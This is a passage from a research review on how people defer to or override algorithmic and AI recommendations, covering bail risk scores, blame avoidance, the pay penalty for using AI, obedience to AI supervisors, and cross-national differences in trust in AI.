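Kentucky's courts provide evidence from real decisions. Within a day of an arrest, an official phones a judge and describes the case, and the judge decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used the same algorithm to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. It was a checklist that added up points, mostly for criminal history, and converted the total into low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14–24).

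At first, judges could hear the risk level but got no advice about what to do with it. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The law did not change how the algorithm calculated risk. Judges could depart from the recommendation if they gave a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the new law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges already had each defendant's risk level, so adding a recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only as information about risk. If they also protect judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient, but only with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

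In Albright's model, judges worry about their reputations, and a mistaken release is much more visible than a mistaken detention. A release without money bail looks like an error if the person then misses court or gets arrested again, but nobody can show that a judge was wrong when money bail keeps a harmless person in jail, because people in jail have no chance to prove themselves harmless.

In an invented example, misconduct after a lenient release brings the judge 10 units of blame, the judge considers detaining a defendant as bad as 1 unit of blame, and half of those who get money bail stay in jail. On average, money bail is then as bad for the judge as 0.5 units of blame, while lenient bail brings 10 units times the chance of misconduct. The judge therefore requires money whenever that chance is above 5%. If a recommendation from the legislature halves the judge's blame for misconduct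 after a lenient release, the cut-off doubles to 10%, and everyone with a chance between 5% and 10% now gets lenient bail.

Albright studied about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. After the law, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half. Albright also compared cases just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, which differ little in underlying risk. Before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 6.5 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. After the law, they were 12.7 points more likely. The increase of about 6 points is large, given that only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail.

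The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change could have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points among people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about these people from the risk level.

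This is strong evidence that a recommendation changes decisions even when it adds little information. The evidence that it does so by reducing blame is weaker, because Albright infers this from the pattern of decisions and did not measure what judges feared. A judge might have become more lenient out of respect for the legislature, as the carry-over view would predict. One way to tell these explanations apart is to see whether judges respond differently when they have more to lose. A study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which Almog discusses in the work on image concerns below, found that judges use algorithmic recommendations differently when they face more public scrutiny, which varies with the timing of their re-election. Respect for authority should not depend on when a judge faces re-election, so this finding fits the blame explanation better.

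Many of Kentucky's judges also departed from the recommendation, despite whatever protection it offered them. Lenient bail rose by 15 points from 31%, so judges still required money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found little or no effect on incarceration rates and very wide variation in how closely judges followed the tools. Albright's result is compatible with the finding on incarceration, since some of the people who got lenient bail would otherwise have paid and gone home anyway.

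Judges also have no manager. In Albright's account, the blame comes from voters and the press. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a qualitative study of criminal courts, likewise describes judges who use risk scores to manage their legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressures. Bank staff are judged by fewer people, but those people can penalise them much sooner.

### Does following an AI protect people from blame?

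Albright's explanation assumes that some of the blame for a bad outcome moves from the person to whoever designed the recommendation. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this always happens. In its first study, 302 people imagined processing bank loans in a team whose work led to discrimination. Those with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 47.81 out of 100 on average, compared with 40.81 for those with a human teammate. In a second study, 602 people judged somebody else, and the gap was larger. For serious wrongdoing, such as falsification, they rated the person's responsibility at 65.59 alongside an AI and 51.42 alongside a human. The paper tested perceived autonomy as the explanation, and the results supported it. On this account, a loan officer who works with software seems to be the only team member who could have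 chosen otherwise.

These results don't contradict Albright's, because the comparisons differ. Someone who works with an AI may get more blame than someone who works with a colleague, and still get less for following the AI than for overriding it. If working with an AI raised Bo and Bf by the same proportion, the threshold would not change. But an employee who assumes that following the score will shield her from blame may be wrong.

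### When following the AI looks bad

In the examples so far, fear of superiors made people follow AI more, but Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found in a field experiment that it made them follow AI less. In July 2025 he hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred images into 16 categories such as dog, oven and truck. In each of 50 rounds, a worker chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time.

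An HR specialist would score the workers afterwards, and the scores would influence which 30% of them got a second job at double the pay. A third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while the rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all of them that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task, so they had no obvious reason to hide their use of the AI.

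Many workers still relied less on the AI when the specialist could see them switch to its answer. They switched in 26.2% of rounds, compared with 30.5% when switching was private. In rounds where the AI disagreed with them, the rate fell from 64% to 56%. Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers who knew the specialist was watching spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better. They were also no more selective about which recommendations to reject, and Almog found that they lost about as much accuracy as they would have by rejecting a few more at random.

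In this case, blame led workers to override the AI needlessly. They were right about 55% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, while accepting every recommendation would have made them right in about 85% of rounds.

Almog then asked where the workers' fear came from. After the task, all of them could choose one compliment to appear in their public feedback on Upwork. The share who chose "confidence in your own judgment" rose from 11.9% to 25.8% when the feedback would also disclose whether they had used the AI more than average. The workers facing disclosure had just read a reminder that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers. The reminder probably encouraged some of them to look for a defence, but it doesn't explain why they chose this compliment over one about hard work or skill.

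The fear also seems to have been realistic. When Almog invited some of the workers back and paid them to pick out the colleagues who would be most accurate, they rated colleagues about one point higher for each percentage point of accuracy and 0.36 points lower for each percentage point of reliance on the AI. Accepting three recommendations therefore lowered a colleague's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Workers who learned that the HR specialist already knew about their strong track records avoided the AI just as much as the others.

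If an AI is right 85% of the time, a worker maximises her accuracy by switching to its answer whenever she is less than 85% confident in her own. In Almog's model, a penalty of 0.36 lowers that cut-off to 49% (0.85 − 0.36) for a worker who takes it fully into account. She would keep her own answer when she is 60% sure of it, although the AI's is much more likely to be right. The actual workers responded less strongly, so they either expected a smaller penalty or also cared about other things.

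A companion online experiment in Almog (2025), *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found that people disregarded AI advice because of how they might look to others, even when looking bad would cost them no money. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a model to show how this could be self-reinforcing. In the model, high-skill workers know things the algorithm doesn't and should sometimes override it, while low-skill workers should always follow it. Because only high-skill workers have good reason to override the algorithm, doing so makes a worker look skilled, and low-skill workers start doing it too.

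### Lower pay for using AI

In experiments, employers pay people less for using AI. In one study in *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), 303 people imagined running a small business and hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work on an advertisement. They offered $47 on average when AI wasn't mentioned, and $33 when the designer had asked to use an AI system and they had agreed. In another of the paper's studies, participants gave a salaried designer a bonus of $31 without AI and $16 with it. Participants offered more to a designer they had known for four years than to a new one, but reduced their offer by about as much when the designer used AI.

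Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Penalty*, extended the research to 13 studies with 4,956 participants and found the same penalty when gig workers received real money. Participants paid less because they thought workers who used AI had put in less effort and contributed less of the central idea. Workers who did the creative core of the task themselves recovered most of the loss, and the penalty also shrank when a contract ruled out pay cuts.

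Colleagues can also punish people for using AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which people gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of peers who had used a language model to complete a task.

Kim's studies show that superiors can resent the use of AI, but they are weak evidence that a bank manager would resent an officer for agreeing with the bank's own system. A designer who uses AI to make an advertisement is selling her own work, and a customer who thinks a machine did half of it may feel entitled to a discount. An officer who accepts a credit score, by contrast, is relying on information that her bank bought and gave her.

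### Diligence or laziness

Differences in how superiors interpret agreement with the AI most plausibly reconcile these findings. Some see it as diligence, because the employee followed the procedure rather than her hunches. Others see it as laziness or a lack of confidence. We can add the second attitude to the formula as L, the blame the officer gets for agreeing with the AI, whether or not it was right. If we leave out any blame for successful overrides, the threshold becomes (Bo − L) ÷ (Bo + Bf). With Bo at 3 and Bf at 1, the threshold was 0.75. An L of 1 lowers it to 0.5, and an L of 2 lowers it to 0.25, so she overrides some advice that she thinks is probably right.

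Superiors' attitude seems to depend partly on who introduced the AI. In Kentucky the legislature made the recommendation, so a judge who followed it was doing what the state had asked. Kim's designers, by contrast, brought in the AI themselves. The attitude also depends on what the superior thinks he is paying for. A manager who wants every branch to treat similar files alike has reason to like staff agreeing with the AI, while one who hired an experienced underwriter for her judgement may wonder why he needs her if she always agrees with the software.

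The records that superiors see may also affect whether staff follow the AI. In some conditions of Kremer's study, managers could compare a decision with the AI's recommendation, so they could easily spot an override. Almog's evaluators saw how often a worker had abandoned her own first answer, which drew attention to agreement with the AI. A bank could report either overrides or abandoned answers to its managers from the same files, and staff might defer to the AI more if it reported the first and less if it reported the second.

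None of these experiments varied the superiors' attitude while keeping the task the same, so this reconciliation is a hypothesis. It is also too easy to apply after the fact, since wherever staff agreed, one can say their superiors must have liked agreement. To test it, researchers would have to find out what managers think of agreement before predicting what their staff will do.

If this view is right, staff in a strong hierarchy, who depend heavily on their superior's approval, should respond more strongly to his attitude, whatever it is. They should over-rely on the AI more than staff in a flatter organisation would if he regards overrides as insubordination, and override it needlessly more often if he despises people who rely on software. The carry-over view predicts that a strong hierarchy increases reliance in both cases.

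Blame also leaves much of workers' reliance on AI unexplained. Making this reliance visible in Almog's experiment reduced it by about a seventh, and workers still accepted most of the recommendations that contradicted their own judgement, presumably because the AI was better at the task.

Blame can only change a decision that someone is free to make. *Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making* (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020) describes a German bank where an AI system took over decisions on consumer loans. Loan officers still had to answer for those decisions but could not change them, so they had to follow the system whatever they thought of it or of their managers.

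## The view that AI does not inherit a boss's authority

On this third view, people obey a boss because of their relationship with him and what they think he knows, and they see AI as a tool or, at most, a weaker kind of superior. Suppose the credit officer's manager had read the bakery's file himself and told her to refuse the loan. To approve it, she would have had to contradict a man who decides on her promotion, remembers who argues with him and might know something about the bakery that isn't in the file. None of this applies when she overrides an AI's score.

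The view can still explain why the officer refused the loan. Her manager made it easy to accept the score and tedious to override it, so she may have been obeying him when she refused. If the same score had come from a website she had found on her own, she might have ignored it.

There is fairly good evidence for the more modest version of this view, that people obey an AI system less than they would a person in the same position. There is very little evidence for the bolder version, that a steep hierarchy makes people listen more to their human superiors and leaves AI with less influence than it would have in a flatter organisation.

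### Unethical orders from a person and from a program

The best evidence for the modest claim comes from four online experiments with 1,701 participants in total. In three of them, participants played an HR officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a personal assistant and single parent of a two-year-old. After they made a first recommendation, their supervisor told them to cut Jamie's pay by $4,151 on the grounds that single parents are absent more often, and they then made a final recommendation.

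Some participants had a human supervisor, a senior HR specialist called Alex Davie, and others had an AI program called CompNet. Participants read that their supervisor would evaluate their performance and decide their pay and promotions, and saw an organisation chart that placed the supervisor above them. The researchers measured obedience on the same 0-to-1 scale as the weight of advice.

| Participants | Obedience to a human | Obedience to an AI | Effect size (d) |
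|---|---|---|---|
| 491 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 443 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 447 | 0.42 (a thoughtful supervisor) | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 320 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. Most of these effects are small. With a d of 0.29, a randomly chosen person with the human supervisor would be more obedient than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time. In the first experiment, someone who started with a cut of $1,000 would on average have ended at about $1,980 under Alex and $1,760 under CompNet.

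CompNet therefore had roughly three-quarters of Alex's influence. This supports the modest claim, but defenders of the carry-over view could fairly reply that three-quarters is a lot for a computer program giving an unethical order.

The fourth experiment replaced the imagined pay cut with a bonus of up to a dollar for a partner, whom participants believed to be real. A human or AI instructor told them to recommend only 8 cents, on the grounds that single parents of young children are often tired and distracted. The result was much the same, which is reassuring because people may overstate their willingness to disobey in an imagined workplace. But the instructor had no power over anyone's career, and participants expected to earn more if they predicted their partner's performance accurately, so some may have treated the instruction as helpful advice.

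The researchers argue that people obey an AI supervisor less because they see less of a mind in it, meaning less ability to plan, reason and feel emotions such as compassion. Their follow-up experiments gave mixed support for this. When they described Alex as poor at planning and empathy, obedience to him fell from 0.42 to 0.26, about the same as for CompNet. But when they described an AI as powerful and able to feel emotions, and gave it a human-sounding voice, participants saw more of a mind in it than in a basic AI, yet obeyed it no more.

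The researchers also raise another explanation, that participants assumed Alex knew something about Jamie from working with her. A loan officer could reasonably make the same assumption about her manager. If she does, she gives his word more weight mainly because she thinks he is better informed, and less because of his rank.

### Which employees drew the sharpest distinction

In the first experiment, the researchers also looked for traits that predicted who would treat the two supervisors differently. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that sorts participants into many small groups with similar traits and compares the effect of the AI supervisor across them. The most important predictor they tested was "compliance without dissent", a general tendency to do whatever one's superiors say. The gap between obedience to Alex and obedience to CompNet was larger among people with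 more of this tendency, among older and more experienced employees, and, oddly, among those who were more optimistic about AI.

This is awkward for the carry-over view, which expects habitually obedient people to treat an AI superior much like a human one. But a larger gap between their obedience to humans and to AI doesn't show that they obey AI less than other people do. Suppose that independent-minded employees score 0.20 for obedience to a human supervisor and 0.18 for obedience to an AI, while compliant employees score 0.42 and 0.30. The compliant employees have the larger gap, but they still obey the AI more than the independent-minded ones do, so some of their respect for authority would have carried over.

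The bold claim requires compliant employees to obey the AI less in absolute terms, but the researchers reported only the gap. They found the pattern in an exploratory analysis of a single experiment, and one sentence in their discussion reverses its direction, apparently by mistake.

All four experiments concerned orders that most people would find wrong. The AI may have lost influence because people tend to dislike machines making moral decisions. A loan officer who refuses an application because of a high-risk score doesn't usually think she is doing anything immoral.

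### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, used a task that did not involve a moral question. Each of their 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept whatever was left. The screen also showed a minus sign, which would change to a plus sign at some point. The instructions gave a rule to press the button after the sign had changed.

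The sign changed after 12 seconds, so waiting cost participants 12 coins, or $1.20 of a possible $2. The expected cost was lower because the researchers paid out only one of several tasks, chosen at random. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Before starting, participants had to correctly calculate what they would earn by stopping at two different moments.

The only difference between the two groups was whether they read that the rule was chosen by ChatGPT or by another American user of Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited everyone. In each group, 313 people followed the rule, which was 64.3% of those who read that it came from ChatGPT and 63.9% of those who read that it came from a person.

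The researchers had predicted that people would comply more with the human. They also tested whether the true difference in compliance could be large enough to matter, and ruled out a gap of more than 6.7 percentage points. Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow Prolific user (3.9 versus 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but this did not make them less likely to follow its rule.

Supporters of the carry-over view can cite this result because almost two-thirds of people gave up money to follow an arbitrary rule from a chatbot. Defenders of the third view can answer that people obeyed ChatGPT no more often than they obeyed an anonymous stranger with no authority over them. The experiment had no group whose rule came from a superior, such as a client who could refuse to pay them. A higher rate of obedience in such a group, say 80%, would suggest that people treat ChatGPT like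 a peer, while the same 64% would show that rank hardly matters in this task.

Related research gives some reason to expect the second outcome. Suri and Gächter found that people followed the same kind of rule at similar rates whether it came from the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or a stranger. A task that produces this result is not a sensitive test of whose authority counts.

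Participants seemed to respect the rule itself. More than a third in each group said they would follow it no matter how few people disapproved of breaking it. The researchers also presented the rule in their own instructions, so participants may have felt that the researchers backed it, regardless of who had thought of it. Bank staff are in a similar position, because they mostly encounter an AI's recommendation as part of a procedure that someone senior has approved.

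### Lower pay from an AI manager

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI systems set people's actual pay. The researchers built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make things from them. In each of three ten-minute rounds, 382 workers tried to make an iron pickaxe while a figure representing their manager watched. The manager then rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

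One group of workers had a human manager who was very good at the game, and a second had a human manager who saw an AI's recommendation before rating them. A third group had an AI manager that applied rules about how quickly workers progressed towards the pickaxe, and a fourth had an AI manager trained on crowd-workers' ratings of recorded games.

Human managers without AI advice paid workers an average of 29 cents a round. Workers under the rule-based AI received 18 cents, about 40% less, but felt just as fairly treated overall, and the researchers found no clear loss of motivation. Whether a rating matched workers' own view of their skill strongly affected how fair it seemed from a human manager, but mattered much less when it came from the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to take a low rating from an impersonal system as disrespect.

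If that is right, the third view is correct that people don't see an AI manager as they see a boss, but the AI can still have power over them. A boss who cuts pay by 40% risks a row, which an AI may avoid because nobody expects respect from it. This is similar to the HKUST finding that people are less likely to appeal when bad news comes from AI.

Workers may have put up with the rule-based AI partly because it seldom left them unpaid. It gave the unpaid beginner rating in only 11% of cases, compared with 23% for human managers, and saved money mainly by almost never rating anyone as advanced. The other AI gave the beginner rating in 47% of cases and cut pay by about 60%, and its workers felt less fairly treated and lost motivation.

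Dong and colleagues measured whether people accepted their ratings and pay. The managers gave no orders for the workers to disobey, and the workers couldn't talk to each other or complain to anyone. The workers were mostly young men playing a game they already knew. They played for only about 40 minutes, and some might have felt differently about the same pay cut after a month.

### An AI agent on the organisation chart

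Some companies now try to give AI a position in the hierarchy by calling it an employee. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from the consulting firm BCG studied how this affects the managers who check the AI's work (*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) on its organisation or workflow charts.

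About a week later, managers had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers told some managers that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, and others that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. They told the rest that the author was Alex, a human employee in the same position. The documents were identical across the three groups. The analysis covered 813 managers.

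On average, the label made no detectable difference to how well managers reviewed the documents. An effect appeared only among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their organisation charts. When these managers thought the work came from an AI employee rather than a tool, they caught roughly 30% of the errors, down from 37%. Their F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged items that were real errors, fell by 7 points from 44, or about 16%.

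They also held themselves less responsible. When asked to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents, they gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager interviewed for the research who said that when something goes wrong at one organisation, people ask why an AI agent called Kevin made a mistake.

Managers in this group were also much more likely to ask for a second reviewer, which makes deference a less likely explanation for their weaker reviews. The share who asked rose by 22 points from 50%, even though they stood to lose lottery-style tickets if the extra review proved unnecessary. Someone who thinks the AI knows better than she does has little reason to take that risk. In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles described the managers' attitude as "it's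 already not my job", which sounds more like the blame view than like respect for a machine.

The subgroup result is less secure than the headline numbers suggest. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, only about 60 saw each label. Managers in the subgroup also differed from the others in ways that the researchers could not randomise, since companies with AI agents on their organisation charts tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, being in the technology industry and daily use of AI, and none of these reproduced the pattern.

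Besides the label, the descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Checking a new tool's work more carefully would be sensible, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not review his work less well than the tool's.

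Some popular accounts leave out the subgroup and report the effect as if it held for managers in general. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, and Fortune (2026) likewise reports weaker reviews. This evidence gives a company that has never put an AI agent on its organisation chart no good reason to expect a single change of name to make its managers careless.

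### Whether a label can confer rank

Wiles and colleagues also asked managers how much authority an organisation should give to an assistant like the one whose work they had just reviewed. When managers thought a tool had written the documents, about 43% recommended letting it make at least some decisions. Calling the AI an employee raised this by around 6 points, which could easily be due to chance, while telling managers that the author was human raised it by 23 points. Managers were more willing to give authority to the human, Alex, than to the AI, ALEX-3, although both had the same place on the organisation chart and had produced the same work.

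This is good evidence that a job title does not give AI the standing of a human colleague. It is weaker evidence about bosses, because ALEX-3 reported to the managers. CompNet held a boss's position, but the researchers did not compare it with an identical program without one, so its title may have had no effect or may have raised obedience from a lower level to three-quarters of Alex's. In the game with AI teammates described earlier, stars marking high rank did not make people trust an agent more overall, although the players had low power distance.

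A bank that renamed its credit score "Senior Credit Officer" would therefore probably not get its staff to obey the score much more. It could increase obedience by requiring staff to give a written reason for every override, but then it would be using the manager's authority, which staff already recognise.

None of these experiments compared steep hierarchies with flat ones, so the bold claim remains largely untested. A direct test would give employees in both kinds of organisation the same AI recommendation, and have their manager contradict it in some cases and stay silent in others. The AI should lose more influence in the steep hierarchy when the manager disagrees. If employees there also followed it less than those in the flat one when the manager stayed silent, that would support the bold claim. If they followed it more, respect for authority would seem to extend to the AI, at least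 until a human superior overruled it.

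## Whether national differences in attitude appear in what people do

Comparing countries is the closest researchers have come to comparing steep hierarchies with flat ones. Suppose the bank has one branch in a country where people seldom contradict their superiors and another in a country where they do so freely. If respect for authority extends to AI, officers in the first branch should more often accept scores they have reason to doubt.

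Surveys have found large national differences in how people feel about AI. Far fewer studies have compared what people in different countries do with advice. These studies found mostly small differences in behaviour, which don't correspond to the differences in trust.

### Attitudes to AI in dozens of countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest of these surveys, which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. More people accepted AI than trusted it, 84% in emerging economies and 65% in advanced ones. So at least a quarter of people in advanced economies accepted AI without trusting it.

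Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared the survey's national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in less democratic countries accepted AI more, considered it more trustworthy and trusted it more. One explanation they suggest is that people used to unexplained decisions from the authorities demand fewer explanations from AI. Another is a general tendency to defer to authority, which is the carry-over view applied to whole countries.

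The trust measure is the most relevant to deference because it captures how willing people are to rely on information from an AI system. On average, a country that was five points more democratic scored 0.90 lower on trust and 0.67 lower on acceptance. After Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for each country's age and sex mix, education, income and familiarity with AI, the differences shrank to 0.22 and 0.23. The link with acceptance remained statistically significant, but the link with trust did not. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes all three links as persisting.

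The adjusted estimates of democracy's link with acceptance and with trust are almost the same size, so they don't show that democracy matters for acceptance but not for trust. The estimate for trust is less precise, and is compatible both with no link and with a link more than twice as strong as estimated.

Low democracy scores are also a poor measure of hierarchy at work, since people in a democratic country can still be very deferential in the office. And where the government promotes AI and tolerates little criticism, some people may say in surveys that they approve of AI even if they don't. Kiss and Rosa-García mention a study of eight European countries that points to a similar gap between approval and trust. People in the less democratic countries had a more positive attitude to AI overall, but no more trust in "AI solutions".

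National attitudes also depend on the job that AI would do. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much doing each job well requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI could ever have them. They then rated their fear of AI in each job.

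People feared AI more when it seemed to fall further short of what the job requires, and this mismatch also predicted how fear varied between countries. For example, suppose people in two countries think a good judge needs to score 90 out of 100 for fairness. If people in one country think AI could reach 85 and people in the other think it could reach only 60, the mismatch predicts more fear in the second country. This explanation doesn't involve respect for authority. People in a hierarchical country might be relaxed about AI managers simply because they never expected warmth from a manager.

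*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in July and August 2023. On average across countries, 76% said they would use an AI companion for help with day-to-day tasks, 61% would talk through a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, 50% would let an AI teach their child and 45% would let an AI doctor diagnose them. The figure for the AI doctor ranged from 26% to 71% across countries. After adjusting for gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information, the most and least willing countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points.

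Some of that difference might come from how people answer surveys. All four statements began with "I would", so agreeing always meant being willing to use AI. If people in some countries tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, those countries would look more open to AI than they are. The answers are also old by the standards of AI, since most respondents had known about ChatGPT for less than a year at the time.

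Countries can differ in their overall enthusiasm for AI yet show the same pattern of trust. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, compared China with the United States and found that people in both countries trusted AI less than those close to them, but more than people they were only distantly connected to.

These questions mostly put people in the position of patients, parents or citizens. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees what they do at work, which is closer to the credit officer's position. Two in three reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. But people may not remember or admit how often they check, and much of the unchecked output may have been right.

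### Taking advice in China and Germany

To compare how much people in two countries follow advice, researchers need a task that is equally hard for both groups. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) explain that the only earlier published comparison they knew of didn't have one. That study found that Japanese students followed advice more than French students did, and were more likely to adopt it completely. But some of the questions asked for the year the Empire State Building was finished or the year Marilyn Monroe died. The Japanese students' first answers were much less accurate, and people take more advice on hard questions, so the Japanese students may have deferred because they didn't know the answers.

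Schultze and Chen therefore designed a task that requires little general knowledge. Participants play a meteorologist estimating the yearly rainfall in 12 unnamed regions. For each region, they see three or six imperfect measurements and make an estimate. They then see an estimate from a colleague who has three or six other measurements of the same quality, and can revise their own. Participants know that the colleague is fictional and that a computer simulates his estimates to match what an average participant would do. So the advice comes from neither an ordinary person nor an AI system that might seem to know more than they do.

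The 142 Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44, compared with 0.37 for the 149 German students. The Chinese students more often averaged their own estimate with the advised one, while the Germans more often ignored the advice. Neither group was better at averaging its own measurements, so a difference in mathematical ability probably doesn't explain the result.

The participant and the colleague had equally good information on average, so the ideal average weight on the colleague's advice was 0.5. Both groups gave the advice too little weight, and the Chinese students were closer to the ideal, so this evidence does not justify describing them as more deferential.

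But they were worse at adjusting to the quality of the advice. The ideal weight is the colleague's share of all the measurements, so it is 0.67 (6 ÷ 9) when he has six and the participant has three. We can compare how much each group's weights changed with how much they should have changed.

| Change in information | Ideal change in weight | German students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague has six measurements instead of three | +17 points | +9 points | +5 points |
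| Participant has six measurements instead of three | −17 points | −4 points | no clear change |

This matters more for over-reliance than the difference in average weight. Meeting the adviser halfway works well when both sides have about the same amount of information, but the credit officer knew about the roadworks and the system had no data on them. Someone who gives advice the same weight regardless of what she knows will over-rely on it in cases like the bakery's.

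Power distance can hardly explain the result through deference to superiors, because the imaginary colleague had no rank. Schultze and Chen suggest that the Chinese students may have worked harder to please the experimenter, since averaging takes more effort than keeping one's first answer, but they consider this unlikely. Germans also score higher on uncertainty avoidance, a dislike of ambiguous situations, and might ignore a conflicting estimate to remove the ambiguity. The German students were about five years older on average, which could also matter.

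The 7-point difference is small compared with the differences between studies within each country. According to Schultze and Chen, the average weight of advice in published studies ranges from under 20% to almost 80% in Germany, and from 24% to 65% in China. How much advice people take seems to depend far more on the task and the adviser than on nationality.

### People who trust AI less but still take its advice

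*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) describes an experiment that measured both trust and behaviour. It compared 351 people from OECD countries, most of which are rich democracies, with 302 people from India. Participants had 30 seconds to choose between three options in a simulated military or rescue mission. A human expert advised them on some decisions, and an AI advised them on others.

Indian participants had more trust in the human expert's abilities, while participants from OECD countries had more trust in the AI's. Despite this difference in trust, whether the advice came from a human or an AI had little effect on how much either group relied on it.

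Kapania's research, described earlier, found widespread acceptance of AI decisions in India, but the Indian participants in this study trusted human experts more and gave the AI no special weight. This result doesn't fit the expectation that Indians defer to AI because their society is hierarchical. However, the participants from OECD countries came from Prolific and those from India came from Mechanical Turk, so some of the differences may be between the users of the two crowdsourcing websites rather than between the countries.

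The experiment also provides limited evidence on whether people follow AI to share responsibility. Indian participants held the AI, its programmer and its seller much more responsible for the outcome than participants from OECD countries did. If people follow AI for this reason, the Indian participants should have relied on it more than on the human, but they didn't. However, no manager was going to punish them for a bad decision, so they had little reason to share the blame.

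*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a larger study, found a similar gap between trust and behaviour. Its 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian (favouring the best overall consequences even if someone had to be harmed). They still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, particularly when it was deontological (appealing to duties or rules, such as not harming an innocent person).

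These people may not have been deferring, though. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish between people who change their minds because a language model's reasons convince them and those who do so because they defer to the model. In their first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found language models just as persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. A good argument can persuade someone who distrusts its source. A credit score usually comes with no argument or a short list of factors, so an officer who follows it has less opportunity to be persuaded by reasons.

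The gap between trust and behaviour is large enough that a bank should not use national trust scores to predict where its staff will over-rely on AI. Employees in a low-trust country might follow the system as often as anyone else, and a bank that trained only its staff in high-trust countries would miss them.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are a useful test of the claim that people in hierarchical countries defer to AI more. People in both countries trust AI less than Americans do, despite higher power distance scores (60 for South Korea and 54 for Japan, compared with 40 for the United States).

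*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, by Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, cites a review of 50 studies which found that people in Japan and Korea have more exposure to robots but view them less positively than people in countries such as the United States, Australia and France. The review suggests that this may be because people in Japan and Korea have more realistic expectations of what robots can do.

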